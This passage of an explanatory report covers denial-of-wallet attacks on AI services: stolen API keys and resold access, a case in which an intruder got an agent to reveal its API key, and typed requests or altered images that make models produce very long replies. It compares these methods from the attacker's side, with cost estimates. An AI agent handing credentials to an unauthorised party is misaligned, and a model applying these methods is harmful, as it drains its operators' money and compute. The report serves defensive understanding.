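| Tire shop in Brazil | about $14,000 | over 600,000 | up to 2.3 cents |
| Jesse Davies | about $18,400 | over 60,000 | up to 31 cents |
| Developer with the training key | $6,909 | over a billion, 99% of them rejected | up to 0.07 cents per successful request |

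The bills for the tire shop and the training key came mostly from the number of requests. At 0.07 cents each, the successful requests on the training key must have been short or sent to a very cheap model. Davies's requests were more expensive, perhaps because they involved long replies, long inputs or generated pictures.

None of these victims had reported a refund. Google's support staff told the developer with the training key that they generally treat any use not caused by Google's own error as "valid usage", even if the customer didn't intend it. The tire shop's owner was still trying to settle the matter after five days and three live-chat escalations. Victims tend to post while a dispute is open, so Google may have forgiven some of these charges later.

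Revoking a stolen key quickly doesn't always prevent large charges. TechRadar describes a developer who revoked one within minutes of a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400.

### A $600,000 theft that went on for three weeks

A much larger loss occurred at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). In March 2026, a flaw in a web app that a researcher there was using to run AI agents silently turned off the app's login. An intruder found the app, asked one of the agents for its API key, and used the key for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so nobody received a bill and the developer bore the computing cost.

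METR says it took so long to notice the theft because its evaluations routinely use huge numbers of tokens and its staff were used to seeing strange rate-limit errors. It also wasn't paying for the tokens, so there was no growing bill to alert it, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

### Theft and sabotage

Attackers who steal service want the model's output and cause the victim's loss as a side effect, while saboteurs want the loss itself. Both can run up the same bill, but only a saboteur benefits from inflating replies. Nobody would pay a thief for 32,000 tokens of repeated text, and the wasted tokens make the owner more likely to notice and revoke the key.

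Most cases with a known motive are theft. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports the largest losses, drawing on incidents handled by Mandiant, Google's security business. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the report's finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents. According to the report, the attackers' ultimate aim was to make money from the models.

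One theft can get so large because the stolen access is resold. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a service that sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and passed almost $1 million in costs to one victim. At that price, the reseller would have had to sell more than 16,000 months of access to pay that bill itself. Pillar Security's report on "Operation Bizarre Bazaar" likewise describes criminals who located exposed AI services, checked that they worked, and sold access to them.

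In Google's findings, an attacker kept creating and deleting temporary accounts while watching the cloud provider's billing page to measure the victim's costs. Although this sounds more like sabotage, Sugue describes it as a way to avoid controls, and a reseller would also want to know how long an account was likely to last.

The motive is less clear in some of the smaller cases. Whoever sent a billion requests through the training-session key may have been running a resale service whose software automatically retried every rejected request, but someone who only wanted to cause harm might have left the same record. In May 2026, an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes (Business Standard, 2026). CrowdStrike, the security company that studied the case, considered the attacker financially motivated, but the request count alone wouldn't have shown that.

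These sources also over-represent large thefts. A lamp shop that loses $40 to an angry customer probably won't call in investigators the way a bank would after losing $100,000 in a day. Minor sabotage could therefore be fairly common without appearing in any of these reports.

### Why an image attack could go unreported

Most of these investigations began with a bill so large that ordinary customers couldn't have caused it. But when an uploaded photograph inflates the assistant's reply, the request looks like normal use. Investigators would probably look for a leaked key or an intruder, find neither, and conclude that customers were using the assistant more. To trace the cost to a photograph, the developer would have to keep the uploads, record the token count of each reply, and compare the two. Many developers have good privacy reasons not to keep their customers' photographs.

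Even unusual bills can go unexamined for weeks. *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results* (Yue, 2026) describes a programmer's discovery of a $600 charge from Google on a credit card statement. The charge came from Google's own web crawler repeatedly visiting a demonstration site that used Gemini to write a new page for every visit. Each page had new links, so the crawler always had more pages to visit. Before finding the cause, Yue wondered whether a project had gone viral or somebody had stolen a key.

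There was no attacker, and Yue could find the cause because all the requests came from one IP address. If many different people uploaded altered pictures, the requests would not share an address.

The lack of reports suggests that altered images do not often cause five-figure losses, since victims publicize bills of that size and security companies are keen to investigate them. But an attack that added a few dollars a month to each of a thousand bills could go unnoticed indefinitely.

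### Asking for a long reply

An attacker can get a long reply with a typed message alone, without an altered image. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) tested ordinary written requests on nine text models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Sonnet model. The requests came in nine styles and contained no jailbreaks or text tuned to a particular model. The study sampled 100 requests in each style and ran each one four times with an output cap of 5,000 tokens. It then compared the resulting 3,600 replies per model with 400 replies to everyday questions.

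All nine models wrote longer replies to these requests than to the everyday questions. The most effective requests included those that named a very large target length, which often reached the cap, and those for text that breaks into unusually many tokens. Role-play requests also lengthened replies but reached the cap less consistently.

The cap let replies grow much more, relative to their normal length, on some models than on others. Everyday replies averaged 310 tokens on Claude Sonnet, 647 on Gemini and 1,933 on GPT-5, so a 5,000-token reply was 16, 7.7 and 2.6 times the normal length. GPT-5's average probably includes hidden reasoning tokens, because the researchers used the provider's token count.

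GPT-5 refused 10% of requests that specified a very large output length, Claude refused 28% and Gemini refused 59%. All three refused at least 73% of requests to list every item in an enormous category, but almost never refused role-play requests. Refusing didn't always save tokens, since several models, including GPT-5, sometimes declined and then wrote nearly 5,000 tokens anyway.

GPT-5 and Claude usually gave replies of similar length when given the same request repeatedly. Feiglin and colleagues take this as a sign that a request that works once will generally work again. However, replies that reach the length cap all have the same length, so their lengths might vary much more with a higher cap.

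The researchers also tried adding a sentence that asked for a concise answer. This shortened replies on most models but did little against requests for token-heavy text. It also reduced the share of everyday questions that Gemini answered fully from 93% to 55%, and Claude's share from 90% to 77%. GPT-5 answered as well as before, but its everyday replies were only 29% shorter.

These tests used a general assistant whose only standing instruction was to be helpful. A shop could tell its assistant to discuss only its products and keep answers short, which might stop many of these requests. The output cap would limit the length of the answers to the rest.

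### Automated searches for text attacks

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents two programs that search for short prompts that keep a model writing. One starts with random combinations of three to seven tokens, keeps those that produce the longest replies, and mixes and varies them. The other trains a small network by trial and error to write such prompts. Neither requires the target model's weights, but both require knowledge of how it divides text into tokens.

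The benchmark measures each result as

over-generation factor = tokens written ÷ context window.

On Phi-3, a small open model from Microsoft, the search program averaged a factor of 1.39 and the trained network averaged 2.70. The factor reached at least 2 in 25% of trials with the search program and 64% with the network. In 46% of the network's trials, the model was still generating text when it reached the test's limit. If this was the version of Phi-3 with a 4,096-token context window, as the paper's targets of up to 16,000 tokens suggest, these average factors correspond to about 5,700 and 11,100 tokens.

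These results probably don't carry over well to hosted assistants. The search program gave the model bare text to continue, whereas a hosted assistant adds standing instructions and marks which words came from the user. Services such as Claude's also end a reply when the context window is full, so the factor couldn't exceed 1 there. An attacker would do better to start with a plain request, which takes seconds to write and needs no search.

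### How the methods compare

| Method | Skill and preparation | Cost to the attacker | Tokens gained | What the victim might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Finding a leaked key or breaking into an account | Almost nothing per request | As many as the account's limits allow | A huge bill and requests that its own software never sent |
| Many ordinary requests | A simple program, and often many accounts | Time and accounts | The normal length each time | A jump in the number of requests |
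| Written request for a long reply | Almost none | Almost nothing | Often thousands per reply, up to the cap | The request itself, in plain words |
| Image made with the model's weights | Knowledge of machine learning and a GPU | From 15 seconds to an hour of GPU time per image | Often up to the cap on small open models | A normal question with a very long reply |
| Image used against a closed service | The same, or hundreds of trial queries | About $8 for 500 queries at GPT-6.2 Astra's price | 7% to 81.5% more than usual | Probably nothing |

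A stolen key is by far the most damaging because it bypasses the application's output cap and per-user limits. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, a thief could run up $82,314, the amount charged to the Mexican team, with about 64,000 requests that each produce a 32,000-token reply. With ordinary 100-token replies, the thief would need about 5.1 million requests.

The best published result on a commercial service is an altered picture that made 100-token replies 81.5% longer. The model would have to process that picture about 25 million times to add the same amount to the bill, and an attacker who could send that many requests wouldn't need the picture to run up the bill.

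Written requests can add more to the bill than images, even on an application with a low cap. If a visitor persuades the lamp shop's assistant to write 1,024 tokens instead of 100, the reply costs an extra 3.7 cents, while the altered picture adds only a third of a cent. The picture's main advantage is that it's harder to recognize as an attack, whereas anyone reading the shop's logs would understand a written request for an enormous reply.

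### Where an image would still have an advantage

Some applications let the user supply a picture but no text. An expense app, for example, might send the model a user's photograph of a receipt with a question the developer wrote. The attacker can't ask for a long reply, but the question is the same for every picture. This consistency helps the attacker because images such as LingoLoop's lose much of their effect when the question changes.

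But the attacker may not know the question or see the model's full reply. *ChronoPatch* needs the full reply to choose which changes to keep, while the expense app might show only the date and the total. Such an app is also easy to protect. If a normal answer takes 50 tokens, the developer can cap answers at 200 and inconvenience almost nobody.

A low cap on reply length is less practical for an app that transcribes documents or describes pictures to blind users, because some legitimate requests need long replies. However, an attacker could get long replies from such an app by uploading an unaltered photograph of a densely printed page. An altered picture would be useful mainly if the operator checked uploads for dense text.

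An attacker with no access to an application could also post an altered image where a shopping assistant, moderation system or web-browsing program will read it. Planted text can work the same way. Feiglin and colleagues cite OverThink, an attack that puts distracting problems in outside material that reasoning models read. It slowed the models by factors of 18 and 46 on two sets of questions. An altered image therefore has an advantage mainly when the system reads the image but not the text around it, or when somebody checks that text first.

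An attacker would have the best conditions if a company ran a small open model on its own GPUs and asked it one fixed question about pictures from the public. Suppose an online marketplace writes 100-token descriptions of 100,000 new photographs a day, and 1% of them are altered. With a cap of 1,024 tokens per reply, the altered photographs could increase the model's total output by about 9%. With a cap of 8,000, at which LingoLoop's replies averaged 7,246 tokens, total output would rise by about 71%.

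Even this might not be worthwhile for the attacker, because the marketplace describes each photograph only once, and preparing a LingoLoop image can use up to 43 times as many tokens as the image would then waste. RECITE's images would be more practical because they take very little time to prepare.
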